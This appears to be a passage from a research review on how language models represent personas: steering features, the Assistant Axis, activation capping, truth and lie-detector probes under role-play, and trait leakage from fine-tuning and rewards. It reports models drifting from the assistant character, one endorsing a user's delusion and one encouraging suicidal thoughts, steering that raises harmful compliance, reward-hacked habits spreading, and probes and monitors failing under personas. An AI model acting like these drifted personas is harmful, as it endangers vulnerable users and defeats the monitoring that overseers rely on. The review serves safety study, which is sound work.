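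The steering is strong enough that almost any direction has some effect, and 72% of random directions at layer 9 also passed this last test. But most of those had no consistent meaning, and none of the 150 random directions tested made a speaker more like the assistant, which is the effect that matters most here.

### The assistant's traits in other speakers

Fifteen of the surviving features had that effect. Danilov and colleagues call them assistant-inducing features and group them by what they add. Six add a behavioral trait, such as offering help, while the persona keeps its own identity. Five add part of the assistant's nature, mainly that it is an AI. The other four bring in the assistant itself, which stops playing the character and comments on how it would play one.

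On average, the six trait features were active in 81.8% of assistant samples and 56.6% of role-play samples. None was active in more than 2% of story samples. Individual features varied widely, as these examples of traits and identity show.

| What the feature adds when steered | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts and validates the user | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
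| Mentions responding to a request | 96.4% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% | 45.9% | 1.8% |
| Reassures the user that it is there to help | 85.4% | 8.4% | 28.5% | 69.3% | 14.2% | 0.1% |
| Describes itself as an AI | 94.9% | 74.3% | 77.3% | 98.9% | 47.0% | 21.1% |
| Identifies itself as Google's Gemma | 86.2% | 11.0% | 22.2% | 67.7% | 28.4% | 0% |

Even the dog has the feature for comforting the user. In this table, the robot has the most in common with the assistant, perhaps because both are machines, although the assistant is closest to Jane in tone and subject matter.

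Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play persona keeps a core of the assistant and adds its own material, while a story character lacks the core. The figures alone support this less strongly than they appear to, because the assistant and the personas were answering the same upset users, so a feature for comforting the user would be expected to be active in both. Someone who asks for a story about an umbrella hasn't said that anything is wrong, and the feature might also be inactive when the assistant gives that person a recipe. The study doesn't compare story characters with the assistant on ordinary requests like these.

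The steering results are less open to this objection, because steering activates a feature whether or not the context would. Steering with five of the six trait features changed the assistant and the personas but not story characters. The sixth trait feature and two features for the assistant's identity, all at later layers, did affect story characters.

### Personas diverge in the later layers

The speakers become more distinct in later layers. In Gemma, 24 of the surviving features were clearly present in the assistant and all four personas at layer 9, but only nine were at layer 22. The features that make Poppy childlike or Jane teacherly mostly appear from layer 17 on. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, likewise found large differences between personas only in the final third of the layers, across several pretrained models.

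These features describe a manner or a subject, and nothing ties them to one speaker. When Danilov and colleagues used them to steer the assistant, 94% of the tone features had a consistent effect at layers 17 and 22. Steered with one of these, the assistant introduced itself as "a really big helper, like a super smart robot". Fewer of the subject-matter features, 71%, affected the assistant at layer 22. The assistant can therefore take on a persona's style whenever something activates it.

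The model may have learned trait directions well before it had an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted these directions from successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Steering with them worked early in pretraining, and the effect stayed stable afterwards. If trait directions come from pretraining, it makes sense that characters and the assistant would share them.

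### Immersive simulation mode

Danilov and colleagues expected to find features for the assistant's way of speaking but found none. Instead, when they subtracted some of the features that make prose vivid, characters started to talk like the assistant. Two of these features, both at layer 9, distinguish the assistant from the other speakers particularly well. The researchers treat them as parts of an *immersive simulation mode*, in which the model writes as the character rather than as an assistant describing one. They later found a similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of samples in which each feature was active at least once.

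| Setting | Gemma, feature 4360 | Gemma, feature 133 | Llama, feature 101460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Jamy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jane | 98.3% | 45.0% | 99.8% |
| Robot | 90.8% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Poppy | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Story the user asks for | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Story opening to continue, with no request | 20.5% | 100% | 85.8% |

Feature 4360 seems to help start a performance. It is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens, mostly the newline before the reply, and its activity depends on someone having requested the performance. Feature 133 stays active over long stretches of a character's speech, but it is much less common in Jane, whose style is close to the assistant's.

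Steering with feature 133 shows what the mode contributes. When the researchers asked Gemma to play Lyra, an elven archivist, it began with a stage direction about her spectacles and velvet robe. When they subtracted the feature, Lyra said, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." Gemma was still playing Lyra, but it sounded like an assistant. When they instead added the feature and asked the assistant its name, it drifted into literary musings about sunlight and ripples on a screen.

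They also checked that the effect extends to the model's general state as well as its wording. They averaged activations on neutral prompts with and without a persona, then subtracted the average without a persona from the average with one to get a direction from the assistant towards the personas. This direction resembles the axis that *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports in larger models. Adding any of the eleven vivid-prose features whose removal had produced assistant-like speech, including feature 133, moved the model towards the personas, and subtracting one moved it towards the assistant. These shifts were larger than those from random features equally aligned with this direction.

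### When the assistant becomes immersed

The mode also switches on in some ordinary conversations. Feature 133 was active in 4.3% of Gemma's assistant samples, although nobody had asked for a character or a story. The rate was highest when the user expressed stress (23%) or anger (16.2%), and it was also raised for disgust, helplessness and fear. The main exception to this pattern of strong negative emotions was playfulness, at about 6%. When one user called the assistant a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle a quarrel over a shared drive, the assistant began its reply by adjusting its "digital spectacles". With feature 133 subtracted, it just offered to help.

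Llama did not enter this mode in reply to a single message, so the researchers had another model play a user for ten turns, starting from twelve emotional prompts. Gemma entered the mode at once, and its feature 133 stayed at about 72% of its usual role-play level. Llama's feature started at zero and reached the role-play level by the fourth turn. Both models' features stayed near zero in conversations that began with neutral prompts. The simulated user was told to stay in the same mood and, if anything, deepen the immersion, so the experiment does not show how often real conversations go this way. In three of the emotional conversations, Llama repeated safety refusals even though its feature was active, so the feature evidently doesn't determine the reply by itself.

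Immersion does not necessarily make the assistant worse. Most of the examples are theatrical or oddly intimate, and none shows the assistant taking on a cruel trait. But Gemma uses this immersed mode to write as a character, and an angry user can trigger it without mentioning any character.

### How far the results generalise

The Llama study repeated the whole procedure with autoencoders that another group had trained. Nine assistant features remained. On average they were active in 74.2% of assistant samples, 56.4% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of story samples. Steering with them did not change story characters, and any effect on a story came from the assistant appearing in it or speaking to the user. Roughly the same pattern therefore holds in two model families.

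However, both models are small by 2026 standards, and both were tested on the same emotional messages and four personas, none of them villainous. The replies are 50 tokens long, which may emphasize a persona's style over its lasting dispositions. The names of the features also depend partly on the judge model. A person checked 191 of the judge's verdicts and found 92% correct, after weighting for how the sample was drawn.

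### One preference direction for opposite tastes

Danilov and colleagues did not test what the speakers want. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did, using Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed a model two tasks at a time, from a pool of 6,000, and let it choose which to complete. From the choices they computed a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more often the model picks it. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activations at the end of the task prompt:

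predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w is the *preference vector* and b is a constant. On new tasks, the predictions for the assistant correlated with its actual utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

Gilg and colleagues also prompted the models to play six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who avoids effort, and Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering and whom they call "evil". Kross's utilities correlate with the assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should predict his slightly worse than chance. But when they applied the assistant's probe to Gemma's activations while it played Kross, the predictions correlated with Kross's utilities at +0.243.

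One direction can represent the preferences of different personas if it tracks how much the current speaker favours a task, whatever the task is. The vector w is the same for every persona, but the model computes the activation x after it has read the persona prompt, so the same task can produce a different x for each persona. In an invented example, the first number of each activation measures how harmful the task is, and the second measures how much the current speaker favours it. The preference vector w is (0, 1), so its dot product with x equals the second number.

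| Speaker | Task | Activation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Plan a burglary | (1, −2) | −2 |
| Assistant | Teach fractions | (−1, 2) | 2 |
| Kross | Plan a burglary | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Kross | Teach fractions | (−1, −1) | −1 |

The burglary is equally harmful in both rows, and only the attitude to it has changed. Adding (0, 3) to the lesson on fractions would raise Kross's reading of it from −1 to 2, so he would choose to teach.

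Gemma behaved similarly. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless counterpart for each, and filled in replies that complied with every request. The probe's reading was 4.52 lower on the harmful version than on the harmless one for the assistant, but 1.15 higher for Kross. As a control, they trained a second probe on a text-embedding model, which represents the content of a conversation without playing a character. Its readings were lower for the harmful replies in both cases, so content alone does not explain the reversal.

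The researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the other. Across the six personas, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 5% at the most negative steering strength to about 95% at the most positive. Steering could even make Kross pick the harmless task, which he would normally despise. If the vector merely made the model follow its persona prompt more closely, he should have moved towards the harmful one.

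On open-ended questions, the same vector strengthened whichever persona was active. Under the Kross prompt, a blind judge's rating of how evil the answers were rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the rating for the assistant's answers stayed at the bottom of the scale. But at a higher strength, the vector raised the assistant's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

### The limits of the shared direction

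A correlation of 0.243 is modest, since it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities. Transfer was usually better. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe for each of the seven speakers, including the assistant, and tested it on the other six. All 42 pairings transferred better than the similarity between the speakers' tastes would predict, with an average correlation of about 0.44. But a probe's errors leaned towards the tastes of the persona it was trained on, so part of what it learned was specific to that persona.

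They also tested whether every persona is the assistant underneath. If so, the errors of probes from *other* personas should lean towards the assistant's task preferences. The errors did lean that way a little, but they leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's preferences, so the assistant has no special status. This need not conflict with the core that Danilov and colleagues found, because a persona can keep comforting the user and calling itself an AI without sharing the assistant's task preferences.

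Several results restrict the claim further:

- On Qwen, the probe predicted choices very well, but steering along it barely moved them. The reversal for harmful tasks did not appear there either, though the gap shrank.
- Removing the preference vector from Gemma left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged. The model has other ways to arrive at a choice, and the vector is not necessary for it.
- When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the assistant's probe was useless on the result, with a correlation of −0.10. On versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had been fine-tuned into various characters, it did transfer.

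The sadist result could mean that larger models keep personas more separate, or that fine-tuning builds preferences in a way that prompting does not. Prompted personas also seem to give up their views more easily than fine-tuned ones. In *when role playing do models believe what they say*, a character the model was playing gave up its claim about the luminiferous ether when the user pushed back, whereas a model with emergent misalignment stood by its false claims about half the time.

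### The same trait under different personas

Researchers usually extract a trait vector while the model speaks as the default assistant, then use it to monitor or steer the model in general. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests that practice by extracting the vectors again while the model plays other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed substantially with the persona, and the changes were consistent across traits and personas. Steering and probes also behaved differently where the vectors differed more.

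Simple geometry shows why this matters. Suppose that u is the direction for cruelty when the assistant speaks, v is the direction for cruelty when an innkeeper speaks, and both have length 1. If the innkeeper shows an amount c of cruelty, a probe along u reads

c × (u · v) = c × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. At 60 degrees the probe registers half the cruelty. If a developer had set an alarm to go off at 0.7 on the assistant's scale, an innkeeper with a cruelty of 1 would read 0.5 and set off nothing. Steering has the same problem, because a push along u moves the model only half as far in the direction that means cruelty for the innkeeper, and the rest of the push goes somewhere else. The 60 degrees are invented, and the real angle depends on the trait, the persona and the model.

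Gilg and colleagues' probes show that such angles are hard to interpret. The preference vectors they fitted to different personas were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.09, but each predicted the other personas' choices fairly well. They attribute this to the size of the activation space, where quite different weights can pick up the same information. A low cosine between two trait vectors is therefore weak evidence of separate representations unless behavior also changes, as it did in the ICML study.

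Training probes on several personas partly remedies the problem for monitoring. With the number of training tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation between Gilg and colleagues' probes and the choices of unseen personas rose from 0.49 with one persona in the training data to 0.71 with four. A detector for deception or cruelty would probably also benefit from examples from several personas, though nobody in these studies tried this on a trait.

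### Story characters and role-play personas compared

Evidence from Gemma and Llama suggests that story characters are further from the assistant than role-play personas are. A role-play innkeeper would probably keep some of the assistant's habits, such as soothing the user, while a story innkeeper would mostly lack them. The gap comes partly from how the researchers built the settings, for the reason given about upset users. They also chose different characters for stories and role-play, so that shared characters would not inflate the overlap. Poppy, for example, never appears in a story. As a result, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the characters.

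Danilov and colleagues measured only how much of the assistant is present in the character, whereas the worry about binding is how much of the character gets into the assistant. A story character without the assistant's traits could still pass its own traits to the assistant. The model probably represents a character's cruelty with directions that can also change the assistant, as the steering with tone features suggests. Neither Gilg and colleagues nor the ICML paper tested story characters, so the shared preference direction is known only for personas that speak in the model's own replies.

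Role-play has a further disadvantage because the persona's cruel lines appear in the assistant's turns, which the model uses to infer who it is supposed to be. In a story, the narration and quotation marks show that the innkeeper's lines belong to a character. When a user ends a role-play and asks for advice, the cruel replies are still in the assistant's earlier turns.

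## How the assistant's character shifts during a conversation

A chat model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A long conversation can therefore change the character the model speaks as, even if nobody asks it to play a role. Lu and colleagues measured such changes in the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### The Assistant Axis

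They first collected examples of the models playing other characters. They listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the models answered the same 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. A judge model then sorted the answers. In a *fully role-playing* answer, the model takes on the role and never mentions being an AI. In a *somewhat role-playing* answer, it still calls itself an AI but shows some of the role's attributes.

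The researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each role's answers to get a role vector, then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Characters like the bard, the ghost and the leviathan lay towards one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant lay towards the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the range from that end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% of the range from either end.

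Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* directly, as a difference of means:

axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the fully role-playing role vectors

The projection of a reply onto this axis measures how far the model is from its default character, and steering along the axis changes that character. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models tended to write mystical or theatrical prose. In base models, steering towards the assistant end produced more speakers who described themselves as therapists or consultants. Much of the assistant's position on the axis thus seems to come from helpful human characters in the pretraining text.

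### Which conversations move the model

To see how the models move along the axis in ordinary use, the researchers had a stronger model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with coding and writing. They drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, and this held for all three models and all three simulated users. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the assistant. They drifted when users confided something painful, pressed them about their own inner workings, or asked for writing in a particular voice. This drift may involve the immersive simulation mode. Danilov and colleagues found that the absence of this mode defines the assistant's way of speaking in Gemma.

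The drift depends less on the length of the conversation than one might expect. In a regression, the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The latest message matters more than the model's earlier position, although the user wrote that message in response to what came before. After a role-play, a practical question about how to say no to a sister should pull the model back towards the assistant, but a tearful account of a quarrel with her might not.

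Coding sessions may be less safe than these results suggest. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from people who used AI agents, mostly to write software. They copied a session up to some point, asked the model to set the task aside, and then asked it an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A judge model scored how much each answer sounded like the default assistant, from 0 to 3. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. After filler, a model might say it has no preferences, but after a real session it might name Python and praise it.

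After one long session, 17 of the 23 models tested scored at least 0.30 points lower than after filler. The drop appeared early and did not grow steadily. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. But the size of the drop depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points, while the pooled verdict of five judges was close to zero. Lu and colleagues measured activations and Ding and colleagues measured wording, so both results can be right. It also isn't obvious that a change in manner, such as saying it likes Python, makes a model a worse assistant.

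### Distance from the assistant and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model is more likely to give harmful answers when it is far from the assistant. They gave each model one of the 275 role prompts with an unrelated question, recorded the reply's position on the axis, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The models very rarely gave a harmful answer after a reply near the assistant end. Position on the axis therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation, and the role accounts for some of the rest. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

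The researchers conclude that leaving the assistant character makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. However, the role prompt was still in the context when the model was asked the harmful question, so the experiment measures how a model behaves during a role-play, not whether the effects last afterwards.

In some conversations, the model drifted away from the assistant character even though no one had asked it to play a role, which makes the drift more worrying. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were concerned. Qwen drifted steadily away from the assistant character and told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama presented itself as having a special bond with a distressed user and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

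### Activation capping

To prevent this, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move from the assistant, a method they call *activation capping*. At a chosen layer, they replace the residual stream h at each token with

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed. Suppose τ is 4. If a token's projection is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If its projection is 1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 4. Steering pushes every token, whereas capping changes only those below the limit.

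The best settings capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and sixteen of Llama's 80, all in the later half of each network. Without capping, the models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of adversarial role prompts, which cast a model as a character willing to help with harm. Capping cut that rate by nearly 60%, though Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its shorter account of the work. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the cap in place, Qwen no longer endorsed the user's delusion, and Llama treated the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

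Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and some rose slightly. None of these tests measures fiction or role-play, where a user might want the model to move far from the assistant character. The limit is also close to the assistant's average position, so it probably alters some ordinary replies.

The method doesn't transfer easily to other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from Qwen in 31 languages. Two separate English extractions had a cosine similarity of 0.969, but the English axis had a similarity of 0.911 with the Spanish axis and only 0.378 with the Swahili one. The difference was generally larger for languages that are rare on the web. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state already lay below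 the limit calibrated on English, so applying that limit everywhere would alter the assistant's normal behaviour in every language except English. The researchers machine-translated all their prompts and nobody checked the translations by hand, but two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Directions for truth under role-play

If a model changes character during a conversation, it may also change what it represents as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They took yes/no questions on general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, and supplied both answers. They then trained a probe on the activations at the answer to separate the factual from the false. For a set of questions,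 they summed

margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

A positive margin means the probe places factual answers on the factual side, and a negative margin means factual and non-factual answers have swapped sides.

The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and it should answer everything wrongly. The margin soon became negative, even for basic science. A simple probe had evidently learned something like "the answer expected here". They therefore trained a second probe on questions from both normal and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to find a direction that held in both.

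Even this probe flipped during longer conversations, including one where a model discusses its own consciousness and another where it describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still placed general facts correctly, but it swapped the answers to questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Correct with no earlier conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
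|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers took both conversations from elsewhere and replayed them as if Gemma had written them. The result was much the same when Gemma held the consciousness conversation itself. When the text had the model argue both sides of a debate about its consciousness, the direction flipped as the model switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction follows the role and that the model's knowledge has not fundamentally changed.

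Stories changed the probe's readings much less than the conversations did. The readings hardly changed after Gemma appeared to have written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious. This is the best evidence so far that a model keeps what it depicts in a story separate from what it says in its own turns, but it comes from two stories and concerns facts rather than traits.

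*When role playing do models believe what they say* reports, by contrast, that role-play leaves the model's representation of truth largely intact. Researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as Darwin and other historical figures, and the model always adopted the identity. But a truth probe scored false claims the figure would have believed only slightly higher than false claims the figure would have rejected, and still classified both as false. The results may differ because these personas came from a prompt, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' model had spent several turns defending a position.

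The choice of probe matters too. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models, including Gemma 3 27B. Half the answers came from personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes could not reliably flag the personas' falsehoods, and several tracked whether the model was obeying its instructions or how likely the answer was. The researchers then trained a simple probe on elementary facts, including some true answers that broke an instruction. It separated true answers from false ones under the personas better than the earlier probes did. The default assistant's view of the facts was therefore still readable while the model spoke as someone who denied them, at least for single answers under a short prompt. It is unknown whether this holds after a long conversation like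 the one about chakras.

### A changed trait or a changed speaker

A model can go wrong in two ways during a conversation. It may still speak as the assistant but show a trait the assistant normally wouldn't, or it may stop speaking as the assistant. Lu and colleagues' labels roughly separate these cases, since the speaker is still an AI in a somewhat role-playing answer but not in a fully role-playing one. But they built the axis only from fully role-playing answers, so a low reading doesn't show which of the two has happened.

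In Ding and colleagues' sessions, the models stated preferences more freely but continued to identify themselves much as they had after filler.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes the reverse happening to Paul, a personal agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and answered its user on a chat service. In February 2026, after a series of automated check-ins, the agent began to talk about Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro traced the cause to the software, which supplied the persona's instructions when a session began but left them out of every later turn. The conversation history remained, so the model could still read everything it had said as Paul.

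He reproduced the fault in a controlled experiment. When the instructions were present on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When they were missing after the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and a single automated check-in was enough to trigger the failure. Restoring the instructions fixed all ten sessions in which he tried it.

Some of the failed sessions went back to normal conversation after the user objected. Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents who he was talking to. Only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 in the control group, which had never lost their instructions. He adopted this scoring after his raters disagreed, but the original scoring gave almost the same contrast. An agent can therefore chat normally while no longer using "I" to mean the persona. Here the assistant displaced a role-play persona, which is the opposite of what happens in Lu and colleagues'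 conversations.

### What remains after a role-play ends

No published experiment seems to have measured whether the assistant still shows a character's trait in its next ordinary reply after a role-play or story ends, though several studies come close.

In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen played a dealer in inside information and consistently answered unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and the model's position on the axis returned to the assistant's range. But the model refused the next harmful question in only half of the samples. The dealer character may still have been influencing its answers, though the user had never ended the role-play, and this is a single conversation.

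At the end of the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues added one exchange in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticises them. The margin for questions about chakras moved a long way back towards the factual side but stayed negative. The margin for general facts unexpectedly got worse. One turn of self-criticism was therefore not enough to undo the role, at least in the activations.

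*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) had models write about 100 words that would make them feel anxious, then placed the text before each item of an anxiety questionnaire. The models' scores changed as the researchers had predicted. But the models wrote about their own anxiety, and the questionnaire measured the same emotion, so the result provides little evidence about traits that belong to a character.

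Some evidence also suggests that a character can last for a while without its instructions. When *ANIMASK* (2026) removed the persona prompt from models acting in simulated stories, the models at first inferred the character from the setting and earlier scenes, but matched it less well as the transcript grew. With the prompt in place, the match held steady. In Fraile Navarro's experiments, an exchange with a person that was rich in Paul's character prevented any visible lapse on the first turn without the instructions in all 20 sessions. If a user deletes the innkeeper's instructions but leaves his lines in the conversation, the model might therefore keep playing him for a while. Any such effect ends when the user opens a new conversation, unlike the changes that *Story Imprinting* reports after fine-tuning.

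Researchers could run the missing test without much difficulty by comparing the advice about the sister after cruel and kind innkeepers, both in stories and in role-plays that the user has ended. They would also have to ask the model who is speaking, in a separate copy of each conversation. If it still answers as the innkeeper, a cap on the Assistant Axis or a reminder might bring the assistant back. If it answers as the assistant but gives cruel advice, the cap might not help, because that axis doesn't separate good characters, such as angels, from evil ones, such as demons.

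## Whether a trait trained onto one persona stays with it

A trait that a model attaches to a character during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, so a lasting trait has to come from the weights. Suppose a developer wants a permanently cruel innkeeper and fine-tunes the model on thousands of exchanges in which he is cruel, all beginning with the system prompt "You are the innkeeper". The training data links the cruelty to the innkeeper, but the model can't access that data afterwards. In a new chat with the same prompt, no earlier text describes him as cruel, so the weights have to link his name to cruel behaviour.

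Standard fine-tuning minimises

loss = −average of log p(reply | innkeeper prompt, question)

Every term contains the innkeeper prompt, so nothing in the loss penalises cruelty without it.

A toy model with two weights, g and c, shows what training might do with this freedom. The cruelty of a reply is g + a × c, where a is how strongly the innkeeper prompt stands out. Without the prompt, a is 0, so only g affects the reply. Both weights start at zero, and training adjusts them in small steps until cruelty under the prompt reaches 4.

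| Training data | Prompt strength a | g | c | Cruelty as the innkeeper | Cruelty with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innkeeper only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Innkeeper only | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Innkeeper, plus kind replies with no prompt | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When the cue for a cruel persona is faint, half of the cruelty leaks to the assistant. A more distinctive cue reduces the leak, and examples of the assistant being kind remove it. Real models have billions of weights and might behave differently, so each of these effects needs testing in them.

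### Chatbots known only from descriptions

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether fine-tuning can attach a habit to a name at all. In *Taken out of context*, they invented seven chatbots with one habit each. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with that country's calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, on sentences describing the chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots replying. They then gave the model a question together with a chatbot's name and checked whether the answer fitted that chatbot's habit.

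After training on 300 identical copies of each description, at most 6% of answers matched it, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attributed to noise in the scoring. Rewording each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised accuracy to 17%. Adding example replies from three other chatbots did not help without the rewording. Larger models did better, and models of all sizes were better at recalling a description than acting on it. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two facts, the best accuracy was 9%.

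These scores are low, and they do not distinguish a model that ignored Pangolin's name from one that gave Pangolin another chatbot's habit. A more informative experiment on leaks, from the same study, used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out replies and training strengthens those that earn a high score. The prompt asked Pangolin for a film review. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a reply in German earned 10. A model already trained on the descriptions soon found the bonus and replied in German 88% of the time, whereas a model trained without Pangolin's descriptions never found it. But the rewarded model then tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names too, even though the descriptions had linked German to Pangolin and the rewards were given only under his name.

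### Alice, Bob and the right answer

Training on examples for several personas helps a model keep their traits separate. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply in capitals under the prompt "You are Alice" and in Spanish under "You are Bob", with a third set of examples under "You are a helpful assistant". The model learned to associate each habit with the right name.

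Capitals and Spanish are matters of style, but a character can also be trained to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on twelve kinds of question to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and wrongly when it named Bob. Bob's errors follow rules. When adding, for example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 31 + 25 = 66.

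The model might have lost track of the right answer whenever it answered as Bob, or it might have kept it and reported something else. To find out, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, then applied them to Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The share of the truth that a probe recovers is

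recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's answers in his contexts, and the ceiling, set by a probe trained on the right answers in Alice's contexts. It recovered 75% when the researchers trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones.

Probes on the middle layers worked best, while those on later layers sometimes reproduced Bob's errors. The models therefore seem to work out the right answer for both characters and apply Bob's rule afterwards. Training taught the models to make errors as Bob without damaging the knowledge they use as Alice. The models are small, with at most 12 billion weights, and they hardly learned Bob's errors for two of the twelve kinds of question. Every prompt names one of the two characters, so the experiment does not measure how often the models err when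 a prompt names neither.

### Describing a trained habit

A model that links a habit to a persona might also be able to report the link. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work on models that misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. Those models agreed with the statement that their behaviour depends in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message, so they had learned something about the condition as well as the habit.

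*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that adding a single direction to a model's activations could closely reproduce such reports, and that the direction was specific to one domain of behaviour. The paper suggests that models may adopt "self-aware personas" for particular contexts instead of having one unified view of themselves. If so, the assistant's account of itself would be a poor check on the innkeeper, because the model might report his cruelty only when it speaks as him. Berglund and colleagues' small models could also describe a chatbot's habit without acting on it, so a correct description does not establish that the model has the habit.

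### Goblins in ChatGPT

In 2025 and 2026, a verbal habit spread from one ChatGPT persona to the rest of the product. Users could choose ChatGPT's personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced this to the reward for the Nerdy personality, which scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

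The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as goblin mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else. Because mentions without the prompt started from a much lower base, the similar proportional rise left most of them with Nerdy, so the persona prompt still made a large difference.

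OpenAI also describes how a trait can spread beyond the persona it was trained on. Developers reuse a model's outputs as training data. If a playful answer written under the Nerdy prompt is reused without that prompt, nothing in the data ties its style to Nerdy. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

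### Distance from the default assistant

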